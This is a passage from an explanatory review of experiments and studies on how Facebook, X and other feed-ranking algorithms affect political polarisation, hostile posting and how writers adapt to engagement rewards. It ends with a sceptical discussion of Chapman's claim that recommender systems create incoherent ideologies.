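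On a typical day, people in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. People in the treatment group saw 255, with 92 from like-minded sources. Posts from the other side rose from 21% to 28% of the feed, and posts from sources with no clear leaning rose from 26% to 36%.

The experiment did not measurably change affective polarisation or seven other outcomes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. It was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of 0.019 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 points on the feeling thermometer. Nyhan and colleagues also estimated effects in particular groups, such as people with more extreme views, but none of the 272 estimates was statistically significant.

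The researchers suggest several reasons why showing people fewer like-minded posts did not affect their political attitudes. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, people get information from many other places, and opinions are hard to change during a presidential campaign. Showing people more like-minded posts might have had an effect, but the researchers chose not to test this for ethical reasons.

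This experiment is good evidence that echo chambers on Facebook are not a major short-term cause of polarisation. It is much weaker evidence about whether uncivil posts cause polarisation, because the treatment group saw only about one fewer of them a day.

A second experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), tested engagement-based ranking more directly by giving some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, disagreement over issues,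 political knowledge or other key attitudes.

However, participants given the chronological feed were still exposed to recommender systems. Iyer notes that they moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube. Their friends also kept the usual ranked feeds, so the algorithm still influenced what those friends saw and shared.

In the third experiment, some Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that they saw less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. They also knew less about current events, but their polarisation did not change significantly. A related paper, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, found no detectable effect on polarisation from removing political adverts for six weeks.

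### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Meta's involvement raised doubts about these results from the start. The academics took no money from the company, had the final say over the analysis, and published their plans before they had the data. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking". But he concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

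After the 2020 election, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes reduced misinformation, and argued that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for them. The control group therefore saw less misinformation than usual for part of the experiment, which could make Facebook's normal algorithm look better than it was.

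Outsiders can't easily correct for this. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* quotes the critics as saying that Facebook made 63 emergency changes to the feed in 2020, and that the public doesn't know the timing or exact effects of most of them.

Courthouse News reports that the original authors replied in their own letter. Wagner told the editor of *Science*, which had published the study, that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming about them.

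The objection is strongest against the finding that the ranked feed contained less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one. It also weakens the finding on polarisation, because leaving a feed that is already calmer than usual reduces people's hostility less. But Facebook's ranked feed still had almost twice the chronological feed's share of uncivil content, so the emergency measures hadn't removed the difference in content that the experiment needed.

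Liu and colleagues also reported in 2025 that, in experiments with YouTube recommendations, short-term exposure to "filter-bubble" recommendations, which offer people mostly one side's videos, had limited effects on polarisation. Stray and colleagues group this work with other experiments on simulated platforms, whose results may not apply to everyday use. A short experiment also can't rule out an effect that takes months to build up.

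### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All of the Facebook experiments started with people who had used the ranked feed for years. If the feed had already changed their opinions, taking it away might not reverse the change.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test the effects of switching both to and from a ranked feed because X let users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 1,200 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and about 3,760 had used the ranked one.

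The researchers compared people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there:

| Change in percentage points | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that matter most to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
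| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four changes from switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the changes from switching it off were. The group that switched it off was about three times as large as the group that switched it on, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of significant changes. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events and found that switching the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

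The proposed explanation for the asymmetry is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. The ranked feed contained more posts by conservatives and political activists than the chronological one, and fewer than half as many by news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones.

Switching off the ranking algorithm stops its recommendations, but users still follow the accounts they found through them. For example, someone who discovers a conservative activist in the ranked feed and follows the account will still see the activist's posts after going back to the chronological feed.

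Gauthier and colleagues checked this by working out what each person's chronological feed would have contained at the end of the experiment. The feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological one. There was no such difference before the experiment. People who switched the algorithm off didn't change the types of accounts they followed.

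This is good evidence that the algorithm changes who people follow, but it doesn't prove that these follows explain the asymmetry. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on for seven weeks and then off, so the researchers inferred the lasting effect by comparing two groups of users. People who choose a chronological feed are older, better educated and more interested in news. The results were much the same after adjusting for such differences, but these users may differ in ways that are harder to measure, such as a desire for control over what they see.

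The explanation could also account for why leaving a platform sometimes has effects that changing the feed doesn't, since people who leave also stop seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised. But that result came from a broad index, and neither of the experiment's measures of affective polarisation changed significantly.

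The conservative shift may also be specific to X. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the effect of a feed depends on what its owner wants from it, and X's algorithm mainly promoted one side. The shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. A feed that ranked posts by engagement but amplified both sides equally might have moved people in opposite directions, or not at all.

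### Experiments that targeted hostile posts

The experiments so far changed where posts came from or switched the whole ranking on or off. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) hypothesised instead that feeds polarise people by showing them polarising content. They noted that showing people more content from the other side had reduced polarisation in one earlier experiment and increased it in another. These conflicting results would make sense if some posts from opponents are friendly and others are insulting.

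Researchers used a browser extension to change the order of posts on X without the company's help. The extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party up or down the feed. After ten days of seeing such posts lower down, people's affective polarisation was about 2.1 points lower on a feeling thermometer than it would otherwise have been.

Stray and colleagues used the same approach in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, but for much longer, with more people, and on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They asked other researchers to propose rankings that might improve society. Expert judges helped choose three of these, and the organisers added two of their own. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension sent posts and some comments to the researchers' servers before participants saw them. The servers rearranged them, replaced some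 or added others.

The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, including a control group that saw the platforms' normal rankings. The study lasted six months, but most people had used a new ranking for only three or four months when they took the final survey in January 2025.

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers measured it with the feeling thermometer and a question about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. Roughly half of the change seems to have come from warmer feelings towards the other side and half from cooler feelings towards people's own side, although neither was statistically significant on its own.

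The five rankings worked differently, and their results varied. In this table, the first two columns of results are in standard deviations, and bold figures are significant at the usual 95% level:

| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarisation | User experience | Minutes per day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
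| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **+0.36** |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties' supporters would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | **−0.51** |
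| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news organisations | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | +0.19 |

Moving hostile posts down seems to have helped, since the ranking that did so had a larger effect than the one that only promoted constructive posts. But the difference could be due to chance.

The user experience score combines answers to questions such as whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful or seen content that was bad for the world. The new rankings lowered the score by 0.038 standard deviations overall, so although they made people slightly less polarised, they also made them slightly less happy with what they saw. Most of the fall came from the rankings that added news or posts contradicting stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that news can be upsetting and that some of the replaced posts may have mattered to people.

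With these rankings, participants spent an average of 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These changes were roughly 7–11%, because participants used each site for only a few minutes a day on their computers. A company that tested the rankings by time spent might have rejected most of them on Facebook and kept most on X. The increase on X also suggests that its existing ranking was not the best possible one even for holding people's attention.

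The fall in polarisation is less certain than the study's size suggests. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. The researchers also chose ten main outcomes in advance, and with ten independent tests there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the 95% threshold by luck. The thermometer change of 1.5 points doesn't reach that threshold by itself, and the data fit anything from no effect to a narrowing of about 3 points.

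Two other findings make luck a less likely explanation. Polarisation fell under all five rankings, though this is weaker evidence than five separate successes because Stray and colleagues compared them all with the same control group. The effect is also similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. Stray and colleagues detected no change in people's empathy for the other side, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news, but they did find a small increase in how much people trusted others in general.

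### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants and length | What changed | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users, 3 months in 2020 | Chronological feed | No significant change |
| *Reshares on social media amplify political news* | Facebook users, 3 months in 2020 | No reshared posts | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users, 3 months in 2020 | A third less from like-minded sources | No significant change |
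| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, 7 weeks in 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X users, 10 days | Hostile posts moved down | Fell by 2.1 points |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, up to 6 months in 2024–25 | Five new rankings | Fell by about 1.5 points |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 0.027 standard deviations, is close to the smallest that the Facebook experiments could detect. The chronological-feed experiment, for example, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.032 or more. Gauthier and colleagues' estimate for people who switched the algorithm on was close to zero, but its margin of error was between 0.03 and 0.04 in either direction, so it doesn't rule out an effect of 0.027 either.

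Whether a study finds an effect on attitudes probably depends most on what the researchers changed in the feed. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts for their hostility, while a chronological feed removes some hostile posts along with many harmless ones. Judging by Milli and colleagues' comparison of Twitter feeds, switching to a chronological feed would cut the share of political tweets that are hostile to the other side by only about a sixth.

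Suppose hostile posts affect people's feelings in proportion to their number, and the browser extension narrowed the gap by 2.1 points by keeping people from seeing between half and all of these posts. Removing a sixth of them would then narrow the gap by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, which is at or below the smallest effect that even the largest Facebook experiment could detect. The true relationship may not be proportional, but this rough calculation shows how hostile posts could affect people's feelings even though switching to a chronological feed had no visible effect.

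But targeting hostile posts can't be the whole explanation. The ranking that added news had one of the largest effects in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and it didn't move or remove any hostile posts.

The platform probably matters too. Almost half of the posts in Gauthier and colleagues' X feeds were political, compared with about 7% for the median Facebook user, so a change in ranking affects far more political content on X. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X in the weeks before the new rankings started, polarisation fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not significant. The effect may therefore have come mainly from X, but excluding these people also roughly halved the number of survey responses, so the study could easily have missed an effect on the other platforms.

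Timing is a less convincing explanation, because the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect during the 2024 election, which was also bitterly contested. Still, people's feelings may have been unusually hard to change during the 2020 election, and Facebook's emergency measures made its feed unusual.

Opinions may have moved on X but not on Facebook because the Facebook experiments only switched the algorithm off, whereas on X it was also switched on for some users. This difference doesn't explain the results for affective polarisation, which didn't change significantly on X whether the algorithm was switched on or off.

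### How large a 1.5-point change is

A change of 1.5 points is barely noticeable for an individual. It narrows the average gap between the parties from about 40 points to 39. If people's gaps follow a bell curve, the average person with a new ranking would be less polarised than about 52% of the control group, instead of 50%.

Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-point fall in affective polarisation with its long-term rise in the United States, which they put at about 0.6 points a year. A fall of that size would undo two and a half years of the rise, or about 6% of the increase over four decades. The comparison is approximate because their survey questions were about each party's voters, while those in the national survey are about the parties themselves.

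Other methods have larger immediate effects. A review cited by Stray and colleagues found that attempts to reduce polarisation produced an average improvement of 5.4 points. Most were single sessions, and the reviewers doubted that the effects would last or that anyone could repeat the sessions with millions of people. A platform, however, could change its ranking for all its users at once and leave the change in place. In an earlier experiment, asking people to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side narrowed the gap by 0.96 points, which suggests that changes to what people see online tend to have effects of about this size.

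The effect would matter more if it kept growing, since a feed that made people 1.5 points more hostile every few months could account for the whole national trend. But Stray and colleagues expect users to finish adjusting to a new ranking within about three months. If so, their result is already close to the full effect on an individual. Piccardi and colleagues' finding of a change of about 2 points in ten days fits this expectation. However, neither experiment followed people for years, so the effect could still build up slowly.

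Changing an entire platform could have a larger effect for two other reasons. The extension worked only on computers, so participants who also used these platforms on their phones still saw the usual feeds there. The people they followed had no reason to post differently, because almost everyone else's feed had stayed the same.

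## How people who post adapt, and why tests on individual users miss it

If people who post choose their words to suit the ranking, the experiments on attitudes missed part of its effect. The size of the missed effect depends on how strongly they respond to what gets rewarded.

### What likes teach people who post

William Brady, who led the Bluesky experiment, had earlier studied this on Twitter. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) covers 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half the people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 Supreme Court confirmation hearings, and the rest about a passenger injured when he was removed from a United Airlines plane. The researchers used a machine-learning classifier to identify tweets expressing moral outrage, which they defined as anger or disgust at a perceived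 wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish.

When people got twice as many likes and shares as usual for expressing outrage, they expressed 2–3% more of it on the next day they tweeted. Brady and colleagues argue that these effects can add up, especially for politicians, whose tweets sometimes get many times their usual response. But they found that people who had been tweeting for longer reacted less to feedback, so the effect may level off.

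These results are correlations. They held when the researchers accounted for news events that affected everyone on a given day, but a story that mattered only to one person's circle could still have brought that person more likes on Monday and made them angrier on Tuesday.

Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an imaginary network, then spent 30 rounds choosing whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more and more often. Those who had seen a mostly outraged feed tended to choose outrage from the first round, before they had received any likes, so people seem to copy what looks normal around them as well as learn from rewards. In the second experiment, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets,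 and they learned to post those instead.

The participants had an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can learn what earns likes, but not how much people care about likes in ordinary life. The researchers also didn't test the effect of ranking. Ranking can affect what people learn to post by determining how many users see each post, but outraged posts might earn more likes in a chronological feed too.

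### Rude tweets by politicians

Politicians have more reason than most people to watch their engagement metrics. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) scored 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress from 2009 to 2019. Each score, from 0 to 100, estimates how likely a reader is to find the tweet rude or disrespectful. The average rose 23%, from 11.8 to 14.5. About 70% of the yearly increase remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between politicians, which suggests that individual politicians became ruder and that ruder politicians also replaced politer ones.

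The rewards for rudeness grew much faster. Frimer and colleagues estimate that an extremely rude tweet got about twice as many retweets as an extremely polite one in 2009, and nearly 15 times as many in 2019. To find out whether politicians responded, they looked at each account's tweets in blocks of 50:

incivility in the next 50 tweets = α × incivility in the last 50 + β × (extra likes per point of incivility in the last 50) + error

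A positive β means that politicians whose rude tweets have recently done well become ruder than their past tweets would predict. β was positive for both likes and retweets.

Speeches on the floor of Congress did not become ruder between 1995 and 2020, which fits the idea that something about Twitter made politicians' tweets ruder. But Donald Trump's rise could have made politicians ruder and their followers keener to share rude tweets. Frimer and colleagues found that tweets to or about Trump explained some of the increase. Ordinary Americans' tweets became ruder too, by 28% over the same decade, but adjusting for this hardly changed the result for politicians.

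Likes can also mislead politicians about what the public wants. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of*, a paper in Psychological Science, examined 6,135 tweets by US senators. Tweets that dismissed the other side got more likes and retweets than tweets that engaged with it constructively, but a broader sample of Americans preferred the constructive ones, if they had a preference. Frimer and colleagues suggest that dismissive tweets get more likes because retweets put them in front of more people, even if a smaller share of those people like them.

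People who post also get rewards from outside social media. *Entrepreneurs of conflict* (Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood, 2026) analysed 2.2 million public statements by members of the 2023–2025 Congress. Members who often insulted people received more media coverage, but they didn't raise more money, win by larger margins or pass more laws. The Kellogg Institute at the University of Notre Dame reports that the 25 most combative members got more attention on cable news than the 75 least combative combined. Posts with personal insults got an average of 606 reposts, compared with 244 for critical posts about policy. A politician who wants attention would therefore have a reason to insult people even if every feed were chronological.

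### What European parties told Facebook

Facebook's 2018 change, which gave comments and reshares much more weight, is a better test because political parties could compare their results before and after it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) quotes an internal April 2019 report on what parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

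Publishers complained too. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook in late 2018 that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He cited a BuzzFeed post about things white people say, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of that year.

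Outside data only partly support the parties' account. A Washington Post article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021) describes an analysis of Polish parties' posts, done by Dominik Batorski, the founder of a social media analytics firm. He found that negative posts were more likely to be among the most shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, seems to have turned negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing party's main page became more positive after 2018. Batorski examined only official pages, while much of the fighting took place elsewhere. The party that reported the shift to 80% is unnamed, so nobody outside Facebook can check its estimate.

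The article also describes the far-right Confederation party, formed in late 2018, which had little need to adapt because it already wrote the kind of emotional posts that did well. It won 7% of the vote a year later, and its social media chief gave Facebook about 70% of the credit. New parties that suit the ranking can therefore grow and change the supply of posts, even if older parties keep their style. Confederation also said it noticed little difference after Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, which is some evidence against a strong effect from that one weight.

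### Why posting didn't change on Bluesky

In the Bluesky experiment, people who spent eight weeks with an engagement-based feed didn't measurably change what they posted. But the experiment didn't test how people adapt to the response their posts get, because it changed only what participants read. Their followers kept whatever feeds they already had, so an angry post earned a participant about as many likes as before.

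The result is therefore evidence against the idea that reading more outrage soon makes people write more of it. Participants in Brady and colleagues' earlier experiments did write more, copying the feed they had just seen. The result gives little evidence about whether people would change if the ranking rewarded their own posts differently.

Most people also write far less than they read. Stray and colleagues report that participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge saw 196 million posts and comments and wrote 1.2 million, about one for every 160 they saw. If the few people who write most of the popular posts changed how they post, that could affect everybody's feed without showing up in a random sample of users.

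### What a test on individuals leaves out

A simple formula shows how a test can miss such a change. Suppose each person's outcome is

outcome = a + b × (own treatment) + c × (share of users treated)

Own treatment is 1 for a person with a ranked feed and 0 for a person with a chronological one. The share of users treated is the fraction who have the ranked feed. b is the effect of a person's own feed. c is the effect of everyone else's feeds, including any change in what people write to suit those feeds.

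In a test, the average outcome is a + b + c × share for people with the ranked feed and a + c × share for people with the chronological one. Both groups read posts by the same writers, so c × share cancels out and the difference is b. But moving the whole platform from chronological to ranked feeds changes the average outcome by b + c, from a to a + b + c.

In an invented example, 30 of every 100 posts a person sees are hostile when no one's feed is ranked. Ranking adds 8 by picking more hostile posts from those available. If everyone's feed is ranked, writers also write more hostile posts, which adds another 12.

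| Share of users with the ranked feed | Hostile posts in a ranked feed | Hostile posts in a chronological feed | Difference found by a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30 | – |
| 1% | 38.1 | 30.1 | 8 |
| 99% | 49.9 | 41.9 | 8 |
| 100% | 50 | – | – |

The platform finds a difference of 8 whether it tests the ranked feed on 1% of its users or takes it away from 1%, but the full effect is 20. The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook resembled the 99% row, because its participants were still reading posts by people who had been writing for a ranked feed for years.

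Running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem. Writers have more time to adapt, but both groups still read what they write. A holdout group kept on an old version has the same weakness. If hostile posts eventually drove people away, they would also drive away people in the holdout, and the company might conclude that its new ranking hadn't lost it any users.

The formula doesn't show that c is large. The value of c could be zero if writers ignore the ranking, or negative if hostile posts prompt other people to write friendlier ones. The straight line is also a simplification, because the effect may depend on which users are treated as well as how many. A thousand treated users who follow a senator may affect what the senator writes more than a million who don't.

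### Ranking as a selection environment

David Clementson, who teaches journalism at the University of Georgia, argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026) that researchers have focused too much on whether a ranked feed changes the person reading it. He treats engagement-based ranking as a selection environment for messages. The ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply available to everyone gradually changes. Experiments could therefore find little short-term persuasion even while the information on the platform got worse.

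As in natural selection, a modest advantage could matter because it compounds. Suppose 20% of posts are hostile, and each month writers produce new posts by imitating old ones. If they imitate hostile posts 10% more readily than others, the ratio of hostile to other posts grows by 10% a month, from 0.25 to about 0.78 after a year. About 44% of posts are then hostile. Individual writers may hardly notice the change, and some of it can happen because successful accounts grow while others give up. The evidence from Congress and Poland is consistent with both writers learning and some accounts replacing others.

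Selection for a style of post can also stop once readers get used to it. Upworthy's headlines seem to have lost some of their appeal this way, and hostile posts might too. Frimer and colleagues found the opposite among politicians, whose rude tweets were rewarded more in 2019 than in 2009.

Clementson's article is a commentary that offers an explanation for existing results and reports no new measurements. The explanation is consistent with the null results at Meta, but those experiments would also have found null results if ranking had no effect on writers.

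### The case for doubt

The claim that tests on individual users miss how people who post adapt has a serious weakness. It becomes very hard to refute if every experiment that finds nothing can be explained by an effect that experiments can't detect. Its supporters need to say in advance what they expect to see if it is true. For example, writers who depend on a platform should change their tone soon after it changes its ranking, and change it back if the platform undoes the change. Batorski's data on Polish parties offer only weak support for this prediction.

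Long-term trends also fit poorly with the simple story that social media polarises people. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro reported in 2017 that polarisation in the United States had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media, such as older people. They later compared 12 countries over four decades and found that affective polarisation had risen in six, most in the United States, and fallen in the other six. Facebook's spokeswoman Dani Lever similarly told the Post in 2021 that if Facebook were the main cause, polarisation would be rising wherever Facebook is popular.

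Adaptation by writers is a partial answer. Older Americans who never open Twitter may still see its rudest politicians on cable news, so comparing users with non-users could miss this effect just as an A/B test does. But that doesn't explain why polarisation fell in countries where people also use Facebook. If ranking has a large effect on how people feel about their opponents, that effect must depend heavily on other conditions, such as a country's party system or its television news. The comparisons are much weaker evidence about what people post, which Boxell and his colleagues didn't measure.

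Alternatively, people might behave much the same without the ranking. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a simulated platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on a real survey respondent. The users could post about the news, repost other people's posts and follow one another. Half of each user's feed came from accounts they followed, and the other half was popular posts by strangers.

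The users mostly followed their own party, and the top 10% of them attracted 75–80% of all follows. More partisan users had slightly more followers, though the correlation was only 0.11. Larooij and Törnberg then showed users the newest posts by strangers instead of the popular ones. Attention became much more equal, with the most-followed user averaging 56 followers instead of 203. But users followed their own party just as much as before, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger.

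This supports the sceptics on political sorting and the influence of partisan users, but not on the concentration of attention, which ranking clearly increased. It also provides little evidence about how people who post adapt, because Larooij and Törnberg measured who followed and reposted whom rather than whether posts became more hostile.

Simulated people may not behave like real ones either. The blogger ncase points out that a language model may reproduce the polarisation described in its training data, or be friendlier than real users because of how it was trained, and that small errors can build up over many rounds. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared another simulation with a study of real people and found that adding news to a feed changed engagement in the same direction in both. This agreement is encouraging for short-term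 reactions, but the 13,835 simulated users went through only 20 time steps, which is a poor test of how writers change over years.

The like button could also matter more than the ranking. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll, 2023) modelled people who learn from visible reactions. In the model, opinions generally became more extreme when people could see how many others liked a post but not how many disliked it. Suppose an extreme post pleases 12 readers and annoys 50, while a moderate one pleases 10 and annoys 5. A writer who sees only likes will conclude that the extreme post did better. This could happen even in a purely chronological feed, and a platform could change it by showing dislikes.

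### Experiments that could measure adaptation

To measure c, an experiment has to change the share of users who have the ranked feed. A platform could do this by randomly assigning whole communities, such as Facebook groups or Reddit forums, instead of individuals. If everyone in a community has the same feed, its writers face the new rewards and its readers see what they write in response.

The platform could also vary the share of people who get the ranked feed, giving it to 10% in some communities and 90% in others. With the invented numbers above, people with chronological feeds would see about 31 hostile posts per 100 in the first set of communities and 41 in the second. Their feeds work the same way in both, so the difference, which is 9.6 before rounding, must come from other people's feeds. Dividing 9.6 by the 0.8 difference in shares gives 12, the value of c.

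Such experiments need many communities, because people in the same community influence one another and so aren't independent observations. Suppose the number of hostile posts per 100 varies between communities with a standard deviation of 5. To pass the usual 95% threshold for statistical significance, the difference between the two groups' averages would have to be about 4.4 with 10 communities in each group, but only about 1 with 200.

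Communities also have to be fairly separate. A politician with followers in 50 of them will write for all 50, so a change in one will hardly affect what they post. Whole countries are more self-contained, and Facebook has changed its ranking country by country. Hagey and Horwitz report that by April 2020 it was giving less weight to predicted reshares in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. But there are too few countries for a very precise test, and companies tend to choose the ones in crisis rather than pick them at random.

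A platform could instead randomise the people who post. For example, it could choose half of all politicians at random, stop ranking their posts higher for predicted replies, and track their tone for a year. The change would have to apply to every reader. If these politicians became less hostile than the other half, that would be strong evidence that writers adapt to the ranking. The platform would have to keep their average reach the same by rewarding something else, or they might post more angrily to win back their audience. Changing politicians' reach would also be hard to justify during an election. This design would measure only how writers respond, so measuring the effects on readers would still require randomising whole communities.

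Such effects need measuring because they can be the opposite of what people expect. *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* describes an experiment in which a researcher and members of Reddit's worldnews forum asked readers to fact-check articles from unreliable sources. They expected the extra comments to make Reddit's software promote those articles further, but the articles fell in the rankings, far enough for most readers not to see the headlines. The experiment compared articles rather than communities, but it measured both how people responded to the request and how the ranking then changed.

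## Incoherent content and the breakdown of shared meaning

If a ranking rewards anger and writers learn to supply it, the resulting culture could be unpleasant but still easy to understand. Critics who say that people are losing shared meaning must also explain why optimised messages would stop fitting together. One explanation is that a test or ranking selects each message by how its own audience responds, regardless of whether the winning messages agree with each other.

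### Why winning messages can contradict each other

An invented campaign tries three slogans on three audiences of 10,000 people each. This is how many people respond:

| Audience | "Cut taxes" | "Raise spending" | "End the deficit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owners | **600** | 300 | 300 |
| Parents | 200 | **700** | 300 |
| Retired savers | 300 | 200 | **500** |

A deficit is spending minus revenue, and most revenue comes from taxes, so a government can normally keep any two of these promises but not all three. If the campaign sends each audience its favourite slogan, it gets 1,800 responses. If it makes only compatible promises, it can get at most 1,600, by dropping "end the deficit" and promising the savers tax cuts instead.

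The campaign's score is a sum:

total = r₁(m₁) + r₂(m₂) + r₃(m₃)

Here mᵢ is the slogan sent to audience i, and rᵢ is the number of responses it gets. Each term contains only one slogan, so the campaign can maximise each term separately, and contradictions between slogans don't affect the sum. The campaign could subtract a penalty whenever its promises conflict, and any penalty above 200 responses would give the compatible set the highest total. But it would have to choose the penalty itself, just as Facebook had to decide how many visits it would give up for fewer posts that were "bad for the world".

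The sum doesn't favour contradictions either. If all three audiences liked "cut taxes" best, the campaign would be consistent by accident, but this becomes less likely as the number of audiences grows. If each audience were equally likely to prefer any of the three slogans, the campaign would use all three 22% of the time with three audiences and 95% of the time with ten.

Politicians told different crowds different things long before they could run A/B tests, but a reporter who heard two of the speeches could embarrass them, and a television broadcast gave every viewer the same message. Narrowly targeted messages are harder to compare. A voter who does see two conflicting slogans may stop believing either, but a test that shows each participant only one slogan can't detect this. The example shows that the metric allows conflicting messages, but it doesn't show how often campaigns send them.

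A feed can combine contradictory claims in the same way, because software such as X's scores each post separately. X makes an exception when it lowers the score of an author's second post in the same feed, which shows that engineers can write rules about how posts relate. That rule promotes variety. A rule requiring posts to agree would be much worse, because it would remove debate. Contradictory posts harm shared meaning only if readers can't tell who disagrees with whom, or about what.

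### Chapman's theory of accidental ideologies

The writer and computer scientist David Chapman extends this idea from single messages to whole belief systems. In "At war with the machines", a chapter of his book *Better without AI*, he argues that an AI apocalypse has already begun and that recommender systems are causing it (Chapman, 2023).

Chapman argues that the software has no political aims. In his account, people supply a huge variety of posts, and the recommender spreads those that get a response. Over many rounds, claims and grievances that do well together accumulate into viral ideologies that nobody designed. Because the software selects these ideologies for the response they get, they don't have to be consistent or lead to workable policies. Another chapter, "Spurn artificial ideology", urges people to reject them.

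In the chapter on "apocalyptic incoherence", Chapman (2023) writes that AI systems have a "proven ability to shatter societies and cultures", and that the resulting disasters might reach the scale of the twentieth century's dictatorships and genocides. Chapman considers human extinction possible but less likely, and also predicts that governments will take radical actions that make no sense to their own leaders.

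X and Facebook have ranked posts largely by predicted response, and experiments have found that such rankings can amplify hostile posts. Some evidence also suggests that people adapt their posts to what gets rewarded. The claim that this process creates new ideologies is conjecture. When researchers switched X's algorithm on for some users, opinions moved on immigration, crime, Donald Trump and Ukraine, where the parties had already taken sides. That looks more like an existing ideology spreading than a new one forming. Wars and genocides resulting from this process are also hypothetical.

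Researchers could test the middle step. If selection creates ideologies, some opinions should start appearing together on a platform before any party, church or newspaper links them. Dated posts would show which came first, although a recommender could still have helped spread an idea that a party invented.

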